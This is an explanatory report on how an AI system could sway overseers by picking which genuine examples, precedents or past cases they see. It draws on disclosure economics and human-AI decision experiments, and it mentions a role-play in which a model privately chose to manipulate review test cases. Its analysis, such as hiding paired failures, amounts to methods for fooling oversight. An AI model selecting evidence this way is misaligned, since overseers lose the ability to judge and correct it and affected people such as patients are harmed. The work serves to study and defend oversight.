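# Can an AI steer its overseers through the examples it chooses to show them?

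## What does it mean to steer an overseer with examples?

People and AI systems that check a model's work often compare it with other material, such as similar past cases, a sample of earlier answers, a competing answer, or a passage from a source. If the model helps choose that material, it can steer the overseer with examples, which means influencing the verdict while everything it shows is true.

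A health insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. A patient asks for twelve more sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation, and the system refuses. A nurse has to confirm or overturn the refusal before the insurer sends it. The nurse's screen shows the claim, the refusal, and three past claims for extra physiotherapy after knee surgery, all of which the insurer refused. Nothing on the screen is false, and the nurse confirms the refusal.

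The nurse is the overseer, meaning the person or AI system that judges whether a model's output is acceptable. The three old claims are examples. They are also precedents, because each comes with the insurer's recorded decision, and comparators, because the nurse measures the new claim against them. They came from a case pool, the full set of cases that could have been drawn. Suppose the pool holds 400 claims and the insurer paid 310 of them. The selection rule is the procedure that picked three claims from the 400. Three claims drawn at random would all be refusals only about once in ninety draws, so a nurse who assumes the claims on the screen reflect the insurer's normal practice is showing selection neglect, which means treating hand-picked evidence as a random sample.

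The examples may also have been chosen innocently, if the rule looked for nearest neighbours (the cases that some measure of similarity ranks closest to the one under review) and the three closest claims really did end in refusal. The nurse can't tell from the screen whether that happened. If the refusal was wrong, confirming it is overreliance, which *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes as relying on an AI prediction even when the system is wrong. The obvious safeguard is independent selection, where the judged system neither controls the choice of examples nor can predict it in a way it could exploit.

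The nurse and the patient are fictional, but the setting is ordinary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 US states. Of those that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that include approving treatment in advance. Some of these tools learn from past claims to predict coverage decisions. Several states now require a human at the last step. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny a claim on grounds of medical need. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas legislature's research department, describes an Arizona law that requires health care providers to review claims independently before an insurer denies them. None of the main themes that KFF finds in the state laws concerns which past cases the reviewer sees.

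### Why overseers see examples at all

The nurse cannot look inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) ranks what an overseer might see from closest to the model's computation to farthest: internal activations, the raw reasoning text the model generates before its answer, a processed version of that text, and explanations written for users. Most people who check AI decisions work from the explanations.

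Asking the model about its own workings is a poor substitute. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether eight openly available models could distinguish real tampering with their internal computation from a sham intervention. None could do so by more than a negligible margin, although a simple probe could detect the difference from the model's internal state. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace is a channel the model controls. Examples are too whenever the model picks them, and they are probably the more effective channel, because a reader knows that a rationale comes from the model, while three past claims look like the insurer's own records.

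The other reason is that cases are easy to reason with. The main alternative is a feature-based explanation, which assigns each input a score for its contribution to the prediction (so much for the patient's age, so much for sessions already used). The nurse needs a view on how much age ought to count to use these scores, but not to compare two claims. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the appeal of examples to ordinary human reasoning, which relies on remembered cases, and reports that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), eleven participants called example-based explanations easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications. One participant found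 that an explanation made deciding easy but was unsure how reliable it was. That worry seems reasonable, since a bad example can also be convincing.

### The kinds of example and who picks them

The word "example" covers several things that reach the overseer by different routes.

| Kind | In the physiotherapy case | Who usually picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | The past claim most like this one | Explanation software, often using the judged model's own internal representation |
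| Prototype | A typical refused claim | A summarising algorithm, or the model itself during training |
| Precedent | A past claim with its recorded decision | A search tool running over the case store |
| Rival output | Another system's decision on the same claim | Whoever sets up the comparison |
| Sample transcript | A log of the system handling some other claim | The developer or evaluator, or a model that reports on its own work |
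| Quoted passage | A clause of the policy, a line of the medical file | The model that wrote the answer |

The rows overlap, since a precedent is often also a nearest neighbour. The last column matters most, and it is less reassuring than it looks. In the usual nearest-neighbour display, the judged model doesn't directly choose the examples; retrieval code does. But the code searches only among cases with the label the model predicted, and ranks them by closeness in the model's own representation. If the model wrongly refuses a claim, the display therefore automatically supports the decision with other refused claims.

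The model has a more direct role when it quotes passages. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes systems that back their answers with clickable links to news articles or government advice but don't explain how or why those sources support the answers. The reader has to work out the connection from the passage.

### Where the picker has influence

In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) formalize the selection rule as a policy π that takes the case under review, x, and returns *k* labelled examples from the training set. Their "justification" policy returns the nearest neighbour among the cases with the predicted label, which for the nurse means the most similar refused claim. Their "neutral" policy returns the nearest neighbour from every class and hides the model's prediction,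 so the nurse would see the most similar refused claim and the most similar paid one. They also define a "persuasive" policy, which returns the nearest case with the predicted label and the *furthest* case with the other label. They use it only to test their similarity measure and warn that it would probably cause overreliance. The nurse would see the most similar refused claim and the least similar paid one, a selection that would seem balanced because it has one case on each side.

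The choice of what goes into the pool can steer an overseer too, before the selection policy runs. Somebody has to decide which years and offices to include, and whether claims that the insurer paid on appeal count as paid. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, show how much the pool can matter when the decision-maker is a language model. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each with a written policy and three past cases that a keyword search had found in the pool. When the pool held near-copies of each request, changing all the displayed decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 71 percentage points. Without the near-copies, the same change raised it by 25 points.

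The similarity measure is harder to see and easier to defend as a technicality. Poché and colleagues list several common ones, including the plain distance between two inputs, the distance between their representations in the network's last hidden layer, and measures that weight the features first. Each can return a different "closest" case, and the viewer may misread why two cases count as close. If two objects are both red and round, a person may think colour made the match when the model matched them by shape. One could instead fetch examples with a second model that mimics human judgements of likeness. Liu and colleagues note that these examples would look far more apt but would no longer reflect how the first model reached its prediction, so the display "becomes persuasion rather than justification".

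The more examples the picker has to show, the harder it is to make a one-sided selection. With ninety refusals in the pool, the picker can easily fill three slots with refusals, but a screen of a hundred claims would have to include at least ten that the insurer paid.

The recorded outcomes of past cases also matter, because a precedent lends authority to a new decision even if nobody decided the precedent with care. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing medical need individually. In a case store, such denials would look like any others. Removing the outcomes does not make the cases neutral, since Yao and colleagues found that the facts of past cases alone still influenced the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models they tested.

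The order of examples can also matter. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones. So a weak claim may look even weaker after a strong one.

What the picker leaves out may matter most. It could be a whole case, such as the most similar claim with the opposite outcome, which the explanation literature calls the nearest unlike neighbour. It could also be a fact within a case. For example, the insurer may have refused one of the three old claims because the paperwork came a year late. The type of case matters too. Poché and colleagues report a finding from psychology that "if only" comparisons, where a small change would have altered the result, raise the blame people assign, while "even if" comparisons, where the result would have stayed the same, lower it. A much stronger claim that the insurer still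 refused is an "even if" example. It would be genuine, but it would make refusing a weaker claim feel safe.

### Selection, falsehood and wording

A model could also mislead the nurse by inventing a past claim or by describing real ones in loaded language. Selecting which real claims to show differs from both mainly in what it takes to detect it.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides misleading output into fabrication, omission (failing to provide relevant true information) and "pragmatic distortion", where true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Selection of examples involves both omission and pragmatic distortion. The missing paid claims are an omission, and the three refusals imply something false about the insurer's practice. Other taxonomies have similar categories. *AVCORP* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only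 favourable evidence. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) uses "selective omission" for leaving important findings out of a report while presenting it as complete, and notes that a model doing this never lies outright.

Researchers have put far more effort into measuring fabrication than omission or pragmatic distortion. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, 18% test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes pragmatic distortion its main subject. One practical reason is that omissions are harder to detect. A checker can compare a suspect statement with the records, but to find an omission, the checker must first know what should have been shown.

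Wording can also steer an overseer, separately from the choice of examples. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating its effect. In the experiment, 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' grades from a table of facts, with an AI prediction alongside. Some also read an explanation from GPT-4o in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change. The table of facts stayed complete throughout, so the effect did not come from hidden cases. In the physiotherapy case, plain language rules won't help, because the nurse would still see three refusals however neutral the prose was.

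Steering does not require intent. Shi and colleagues count output as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs, whether it results from a side effect of training or from the pursuit of a goal. This report likewise defines steering by its effect on the overseer, and both a crude retrieval rule and a scheming model can have that effect.

### Three separate questions

Steering an overseer with examples involves three separate questions: whether examples move the overseer's judgement, whether it matters which examples the overseer sees, and whether AI systems choose examples in their own favour. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. If any three similar claims moved the nurse equally, the model would gain nothing by picking among them. And the choice of examples could matter a great deal even if no AI system exploited it.

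An experimenter can test whether examples affect judgement by comparing people who see them with people who don't. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Also showing people the three training images most similar to the one being classified raised their accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% on a broad set of photographs, but lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% on dog breeds. A comparison like this cannot show how three other images would have affected accuracy.

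Testing whether the choice of examples affects an overseer's judgment requires keeping the number of examples fixed while changing their source. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave people five bird photographs with each label to check. Their accuracy was 54.6% when all five photographs came from the species the classifier had predicted, and 64.6% when the photographs came one each from the five species it ranked most likely. The first selection rule wasn't designed to make the classifier look good. That makes the gap more worrying, because a rule designed to do so could presumably do it better.

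Experiments on reviewers can't show whether AI systems favour themselves when they choose examples. That evidence has to come from watching models choose, and some of it is thin. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a prompt cast the model GPT-oss-120B as a system that advises judges on sentencing and faces a compliance review after a bad audit. The model could report the problem in full or manipulate the test cases for the review. It gave reporting as its public choice and manipulation as its private one. But the prompt supplied the option to manipulate, and the model only picked an answer in a role-play and did not select any test cases.

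## What can be gained by choosing among true examples?

Suppose an AI system has handled 20 cases, and an overseer has to decide whether to trust it with more. A good system would have got 19 right and a poor one 14, and the overseer thinks the system is equally likely to be good or poor. The overseer sees three of the 20 cases, each with a reliable verdict on whether the system was right.

If someone draws the three examples at random, the probability that a good system is right on all of them is 19/20 × 18/19 × 17/18, or 0.85. For a poor system, it is 14/20 × 13/19 × 12/18, or about 0.32. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence, so three successes should raise the overseer's belief that the system is good from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.32), or about 73%. If the draw includes a mistake, that belief should fall to about 18%.

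If the system picks the three cases itself, it can always show three successes, because a good system has 19 to choose from and a poor one has 14. Three successes are therefore equally likely from either system, and an overseer's belief that the system is good should stay at 50%. An overseer who treats the cases as a random sample will still raise that belief to 73%, so the system gains 23 percentage points by picking, even though every case is genuine.

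The effect on decisions can be larger than the 23-point figure suggests. Suppose the overseer approves any system that seems more than 60% likely to be good. With random draws, the overseer approves 85% of good systems and 32% of poor ones. With picked cases, an overseer showing selection neglect approves every system, good or poor, while one who fully corrects for the picking approves none, so good systems are turned down even though nobody has been deceived. An overseer who puts even odds on the cases having been picked should estimate about a 58% chance that the system is good.

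Asking for more examples makes the error worse before it cures it:

| Successes shown | Chance in a random draw, good system | Chance in a random draw, poor system | Belief in the good system if the overseer assumes a random draw | Belief if the overseer knows the system picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 32% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 13% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 99% | 50% |
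| 15 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Ten hand-picked successes are no evidence that a system is good, although they look like near-proof. A poor system with 14 successes in a pool of 20 cases can also show ten. It cannot show fifteen, so fifteen successes do prove that a system is better than that, provided the overseer knows the pool holds only 20 cases. In a pool of 200 with the same success rates, a poor system would have 140 successes and could easily show fifteen.

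### When scepticism forces everything out

Economists have a well-known argument, called the unravelling argument, that choosing among true examples shouldn't work at all. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, trace it to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). In it, each seller knows how good their product is and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. The seller of the best product has a reason to prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has something less than the best, so they offer less. That gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller in turn until only the worst has nothing to gain from disclosure.

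Suppose the system may show its overseer as many of the 20 cases as it likes. If it shows only 12 successes, a sceptical overseer will count the other eight cases as mistakes, so the system does better by showing every success it has. A poor system will then show 14 and a good one 19. The overseer can therefore tell which kind of system it is, even though neither kind shows any mistakes.

The argument fails when the limit is three cases, because both systems can fill all three places and leave no gap for the overseer to be sceptical about. Milgrom also analysed this situation, and Haghtalab and colleagues describe his model as one where a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of data points always reveals the most favourable ones.

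The argument also fails when the overseer doesn't know what information the system has. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed this for a receiver who is unsure whether the sender has any information. Suppose a decision is equally likely to be right or wrong, and there is a 50% chance that an auditor has rechecked it. The system shows a favourable audit and hides an unfavourable one. If the overseer knew that an audit existed, they could infer from not seeing it that the decision was wrong. But the overseer sees no audit three quarters of the time: half the time because nobody did one, and a quarter of the time because the system hid it. The decision is right in a third of those cases, so an overseer who sees no audit should put the chance that it is right at 33% instead of zero. The system therefore gains by hiding an unfavourable audit.

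Choosing examples can also hide mistakes when the overseer doesn't know how many cases the system handled. If the system shows 12 successes and may have handled either 12 cases or 20, the overseer can't assume that it left out eight mistakes, because there may have been no other cases.

### What happens as the pool grows

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends Milgrom's model to cases between full disclosure and a tiny selection. A sender knows the true state of the world and holds N independent pieces of evidence about it, but can show at most K of them. The receiver wants to guess the state correctly, while the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. Farina and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the sender shows the K most favourable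 pieces and the receiver expects this.

They measure what the receiver learns by the correlation between the true state and the guess. This correlation always rises with K if the pool is fixed, but if K is fixed and the pool keeps growing, it eventually falls to zero, because even a sender with bad news will find K pieces of the best kind.

A larger pool can still help the receiver before the correlation falls to zero. In the laboratory version, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability. A ball from the red urn carries the letter A 45% of the time, and a ball from the yellow urn 10% of the time. The other balls carry B, C or D. The sender wants the receiver to believe the urn is red. When the sender can show three balls, the predicted correlation is 0.70 with a pool of three, 0.85 with a pool of ten and 0.24 with a pool of fifty. When the sender can show only one ball, the correlations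 for the same pool sizes are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.05.

The rise and fall come from changes in who can show three As. With ten balls, a sender with a red urn has at least three As about 90% of the time and a sender with a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. With fifty balls, the yellow sender has at least three As 89% of the time, so showing them is very weak evidence. The 15-case row in the table above works for the same reason as the ten-ball pool, which is that picked examples are informative when a poor system can rarely match what a good one can show.

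*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives general conditions under which a decision maker is better or worse off seeing the highest results from a large batch than the same number of random ones. The conditions depend on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given value divided by the probability of getting that value or less. Selection always helps the decision maker if this rate is log-supermodular, which roughly means that a better state raises the rate by a larger proportion at high values than at low ones, and always does harm if the pattern is reversed (log-submodular). Selection helps when measurements have normally distributed error.

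The University of Copenhagen's research summary *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who could ask questions at random or let the candidate choose from a larger batch. To see how choice could help, suppose scores are normally distributed around a candidate's true ability with a standard deviation of one point. A single random score typically misses by about a point. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 points too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.43. An examiner who knows that the candidate submitted the best of 100 can subtract 2.5 and get a better estimate than from a random score.

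This benefit is real, but it depends on the examiner knowing the size of the batch. An examiner who thinks the score was the best of ten will subtract only 1.5 points and rate the candidate a full point too high. One who thinks the score was picked at random will rate the candidate 2.5 points too high. The benefit also depends on a scoring scale that leaves room for better examples to score higher. If an overseer can mark cases only as right or wrong, then once the pool holds three successes, a bigger pool can't produce a better-looking three. As pools grow, good and poor systems therefore end up showing the overseer the same results.

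So far the sender has wanted the most favourable verdict possible. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a much milder disagreement is enough to spoil communication. Their sender has *n* anecdotes, each equal to the true state θ plus random noise, and must send exactly one to the receiver, who then takes an action *a*. The receiver's ideal action is θ + M_R and the sender's is θ + M_S, and each one's loss is the squared distance between *a* and their ideal. Both therefore want the action to depend on the truth, and their ideals differ only by M_S − M_R.

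With many anecdotes, the sender almost certainly has one very close to θ, and sending it would tell the receiver nearly everything. But if the two want even slightly different actions, the sender instead sends something near the largest or smallest anecdote. A sender who wants a slightly higher action picks a slightly high anecdote. The receiver expects this and discounts it, so the sender has to go higher to get the same result, and the receiver discounts it further. The escalation stops only in the tail, where anecdotes are so sparse that the sender often can't find a slightly higher one.

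The receiver in this model is perfectly rational and isn't misled on average, but its estimate is less precise, because an extreme anecdote is a poor guide to the middle of the distribution even after the right correction. Extreme values are more common under fat-tailed noise, such as the Laplace distribution, than under a normal curve. With such noise, the receiver may do better with a like-minded sender who has one anecdote than with an expert who has thousands but slightly different preferences.

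### Do people allow for the picking?

These models assume that receivers correct properly for selection. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people do so when the selection rule is simple and they know it. Participants in a Bonn laboratory estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

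In one round the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but the two hidden ones must both be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate is 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 110. The 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers gave a median answer of 120.

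Enke scored each answer from 0 (a full correction) to 1 (a plain average of the visible numbers). Selection raised this neglect score by 0.4 to 0.6 compared with the control group. Across three versions of the task, 60% of people were best described as either fully correct or fully neglectful, rather than in between, and the share was 87% among those who answered consistently. If overseers behave the same way, some of those who see three hand-picked successes will stay at 50% and others will go to 73%.

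Almost 80% of participants could correctly state the average of numbers drawn only from above or only from below 100, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Enke argues that the hidden numbers never came to mind, and further versions of the experiment support this. A one-line hint to consider the numbers that the computer had not shown cut median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1 and mean neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. Harder sums increased neglect, even when every hidden number was 70 and so just as easy to fill in. Many people also ignored the hidden numbers when the computer chose the visible ones at random, so part of what looks like a failure to understand selection is a more general habit of averaging whatever is on the screen.

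A warning beside the examples might help a lot, at least for a short task. Practice may not help. Enke gave one group six rounds in which they saw the true answer after each pair, and their neglect in later rounds was no lower.

People make a related mistake when they can see that evidence is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They revealed more bad news because they expected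 receivers to become more suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not.

Farina and colleagues tested hiding and picking in the same experiment, in which 414 students at Columbia and New York University played the urn game for 30 rounds. When the pool was no larger than the number of balls the sender could show, senders left about a third of the places blank. With a pool of fifty, they filled at least 97% of the places, mostly with their best balls. Requiring senders to show a fixed number of items would therefore do little to prevent picking, since senders with a large pool already show nearly as many as they can.

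The receivers did make some allowance for this. When shown a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% if the pool held one ball and 64% if it held fifty. If every sender had shown the best ball available, the right answer for the larger pool would have been almost exactly 50%, but some didn't, so a somewhat higher guess was reasonable. Given what senders actually did, receivers made about two thirds of the correction they needed. For messages of equal quality, they lowered their guesses by 17 points instead of the ideal 26 when senders could show one ball, and by 28 instead of 43 when senders could show three.

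This failure is milder than the one Enke found, perhaps because the experiments were designed differently. The students in the urn game played against other people and learned after each round which balls the sender had held. Farina and colleagues also analysed only the last 15 rounds, when players had some experience. A nurse who wrongly confirms a refusal may never hear about it unless the patient appeals, and nobody will tell the nurse which past claims were missing from the screen.

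People may also find it harder to recognize selection when a better-informed party chooses the examples. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated, though they weren't trying to persuade anyone.

### Which assumptions fit an AI system

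These models all assume the evidence is genuine, so they fit an AI system that takes its examples from a log the overseer can check, but not one that writes its own summaries of past cases.

The limit on how much the sender can show also applies here. Farina and colleagues suggest that such a limit may exist because the receiver can't take in more, which fits a nurse with a queue of claims fairly well. Their worst result for the receiver, a predicted correlation of 0.05, came from showing one item out of fifty. A system that can search an insurer's archive may have thousands to choose from.

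The assumption that fits worst is that the receiver knows the size of the pool. Farina et al. and Haghtalab et al. both make it common knowledge. Farina et al. did so to rule out mistaken beliefs about the pool as an explanation for people's errors, and they note that in practice often only the sender knows the size. They also analysed a simple version with an uncertain pool size, two states, two kinds of evidence and one item on display, and the main patterns remained. Uncertainty about the pool therefore doesn't protect the overseer. It also undermines the case for helpful selection, because an overseer who can't tell whether an example is the best of ten or the best of 10,000 doesn't know how much to discount it for selection.

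Real cases also differ from one another in more ways than lettered balls do. A past claim can resemble the present one in the operation, the patient's age or the state of the paperwork, and a system with access to the archive can choose which resemblance to show. Haghtalab and colleagues cite work by Martini (2018) in which unravelling fails when information has several dimensions, so scepticism is probably less effective here too.

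The models assume a sender who wants a particular verdict, and whether an AI system has that preference depends on how developers train it. In the urn game, when human senders could show three balls out of fifty, about 17% avoided showing misleadingly good balls from a yellow urn. They earned roughly 51 points a round, against 65 for those who picked freely. Partly because of them, the senders' choices carried more information than the theory predicted (a correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.22). A system trained only to win approval would have no reason to accept a lower score. But an overseer can make the 73% mistake even when the sender has no motive, for instance when retrieval software returns only cases with the predicted label.

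Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a sender who can commit to a selection rule before seeing the evidence. For common distributions such as the normal, that sender generally passes on the most representative anecdote, however far apart the two sides' preferences are. A rational receiver would correct for any slant in a known rule, so the slant would gain the sender nothing and would reduce precision for both sides. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a newspaper's good reputation may let it commit in this way. A developer could do so more directly, by fixing a selection rule in code before the system handles a claim, so an AI system may be easier to deal with than a human advocate in this respect. The nurse would still need some way to check that the rule had selected the three claims on the screen.

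## Do examples make people accept wrong outputs?

Experiments that compare people who see examples with people who don't are most informative when both groups judge the same outputs and results for the wrong outputs are reported separately. If examples make people more likely to accept any output, they can accept more wrong outputs while their overall accuracy stays the same or even rises, because they also accept more correct ones.

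Few experiments follow this design exactly. Most use pictures, because people without training can judge them, and in nearly all of them the examples are nearest neighbours that software retrieved by a fixed rule. They therefore measure how ordinary examples affect people when nobody is trying to persuade them.

### Handwritten digits

Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane showed people 30 handwritten digits, each with the label a neural network had given it. Six of the labels were wrong. When three similar digits from the network's training data appeared beside a wrong label, people rated that label as more correct. The similar digits made no difference to their ratings of correct labels or to their trust in the system.

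*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) repeated the test with 349 people in two experiments. The comparison group also saw three labelled digits, but these were unrelated to the one under review. The screens therefore looked much the same, and any difference had to come from the content of the examples. The wrong labels were real mistakes by the network, and most were understandable. For instance, it had labelled one 6 as a 0, and the neighbours it retrieved were 0s that looked like 6s.

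People rated how far they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In the first experiment, wrong labels scored 1.82 on average with nearest neighbours and 1.62 without. In the second, they scored 1.40 and 1.24. Right labels scored about the same either way, and trust in the system again did not change.

These effects are small. A rise of 0.2 is a twentieth of the scale's range, and all these averages are below 2, so most people still thought the wrong labels were wrong. The number of mistakes people saw had a much larger influence. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings of wrong labels, while the neighbours accounted for 3%. People judged each mistake more leniently when they saw more of them, even though they trusted the system less.

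A small average rise in ratings can still reflect a serious effect. A rise of 0.2 could mean that one answer in five moved up by a single point, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that one answer in twenty jumped from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and an insurer whose nurses changed their minds that often would send out many bad refusals.

The participants had been reading digits since early childhood, so they were also harder to fool about digits than about almost anything else. A nurse deciding whether a knee needs twelve more sessions of physiotherapy is much less certain of the right answer.

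### Unfamiliar material

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested how well people spot wrong labels on characters they don't know. They showed 96 English speakers familiar digits and numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants first saw a typical version of each character, and every label they judged came with three nearest neighbours. They spotted 77% of the wrong labels on familiar digits and 43% on Kannada numerals. They rated wrong Kannada labels 3.15 on average, slightly on the side of agreement.

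Participants also rated how helpful the neighbours were when the label was wrong, giving them 3.71 out of 5 in Kannada and 3.49 for familiar digits. So they found them no less helpful in the script where they missed most of the mistakes. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in both scripts.

Ford and Keane conclude that nearest-neighbour examples did not help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their design can't establish that, because everyone saw examples. The 34-point gap measures the effect of unfamiliarity, and people who saw no examples might have missed just as many mistakes. The experiment does show that examples don't make up for not knowing the subject, and that people may not notice this.

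Examples can also change how people see something they know well. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people looked at 60 photographs. They said whether each one had to do with baseball, then predicted whether an image classifier would label it as baseball. With each of the last 40 photographs, one group also saw the four images closest to it according to the classifier's features.

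That group had answered the baseball question correctly for 98.9% of photographs before the neighbours appeared. With neighbours, its accuracy fell to 92.4% in the next block of 20 photographs and 93.4% in the last block. The comparison group stayed at about 98% throughout. On one photograph, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those who didn't.

The screen showed no recommendation when people answered, so they weren't deferring to the AI. The neighbours seem to have changed how people read the picture. If reviewers have already seen the examples, a safeguard that asks them to form their own view first may not get an independent one.

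The effect would probably be smaller with typical neighbours, since Glasgow and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category. Some participants may also have confused the two questions. Their main task was to predict the classifier's labels, and the neighbours helped them do it. In the last block, people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for the others. Still, the share of photographs that people got wrong rose from about 1% to about 7%, on a question that almost everyone could answer unaided.

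### Accepting and rejecting bird labels

An overseer accepts or rejects outputs, which differs from rating or predicting them. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked people to accept or reject a classifier's species labels for bird photographs. Half of the labels were wrong. One group of 60 saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Another group of 59 also saw up to five nearest neighbours, all from the species the classifier had named.

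People who saw neighbours accepted about 67% of the wrong labels, and people who didn't accepted about 59%. The appendix to *Visual correspondence-based explanations* also reports that people accepted 81.5% of all labels with neighbours and 74.3% without. These figures imply that they accepted about 96% of right labels with neighbours and 90% without. Seeing neighbours made people more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, and overall accuracy hardly changed (64.8% with neighbours, 65.5% without).

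Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suspect that neighbours fool people because they resemble the photograph by design, even when the label is wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher and retrieved flycatchers that looked like the bird in the photograph. All four people who saw them accepted the wrong label. The most common mistake in the neighbour group was accepting "western gull" as the label for a California gull, which 21 people did.

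The eight-point difference calls for some caution because the two groups judged the work of different classifiers on different photographs, and one group may have had harder birds. Before each decision, both groups also saw six representative photographs of the species that the classifier had named. The experiment therefore measured what lookalikes add for people who have already seen typical cases. It did not test how people would do with no photographs for comparison.

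### Examples that expose mistakes

Examples can also help people catch errors. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on everyday photographs and dog breeds, people who saw nearest neighbours judged labels on the everyday photographs correctly 76.1% of the time. People who saw one of three kinds of heat map, which colour the parts of an image that stand out or that influenced the classifier, were correct 72.1% to 73.9% of the time. In a small test on machine learning researchers, accuracy was 76.7% for the six who saw neighbours and 68.0% for the five who saw heat maps.

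Neighbours helped people here to reject wrong labels because people could see when the neighbours didn't match the image. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, even the most similar lorikeets it retrieved had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heat map tended to highlight the bird whether the label was right or wrong. Neighbours also helped people to accept right labels that they might have doubted. In one photograph, an African hunting dog was partly hidden, and the neighbours showed clearly what the animal should look like.

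Chen and colleagues found another way examples can expose an AI's mistake. They asked 26 people to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job someone had, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Half of the predictions came with the two most similar past cases, and the other half came with feature scores. For each past case, the display showed the AI's prediction and the true answer, so people could see whether the AI had been right.

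On the selected cases, the AI was right 62.5% of the time and people working alone about 60%. With the AI and examples, people were right about 71% of the time on both tasks. With the AI and feature scores, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on jobs.

Each kind of explanation accompanied 78 wrong AI predictions. In the set explained with examples, people got 38 cases right working alone and 34 right after seeing the AI's prediction and the examples. In the set explained with feature scores, they fell from 31 right to 16. Examples therefore did not make people more accurate than they had been alone on the cases the AI got wrong, but they mostly kept people from being misled, which feature scores failed to do.

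Whether the examples spared them depended heavily on the AI's record in the two past cases:

| AI's record on the two similar cases | Wrong predictions with this display | People who still reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 |
| Right on one, wrong on one | 22 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 |

Two past failures shown beside a prediction were a reliable warning that it was wrong, because they never appeared beside a correct prediction. Participants who noticed them said they felt surer of their own view and looked for reasons why the AI had gone wrong. When a wrong prediction appeared beside two successes, people missed the mistake almost three quarters of the time. An AI system that could choose which past cases to show could easily prevent the warning by never showing two failures together.

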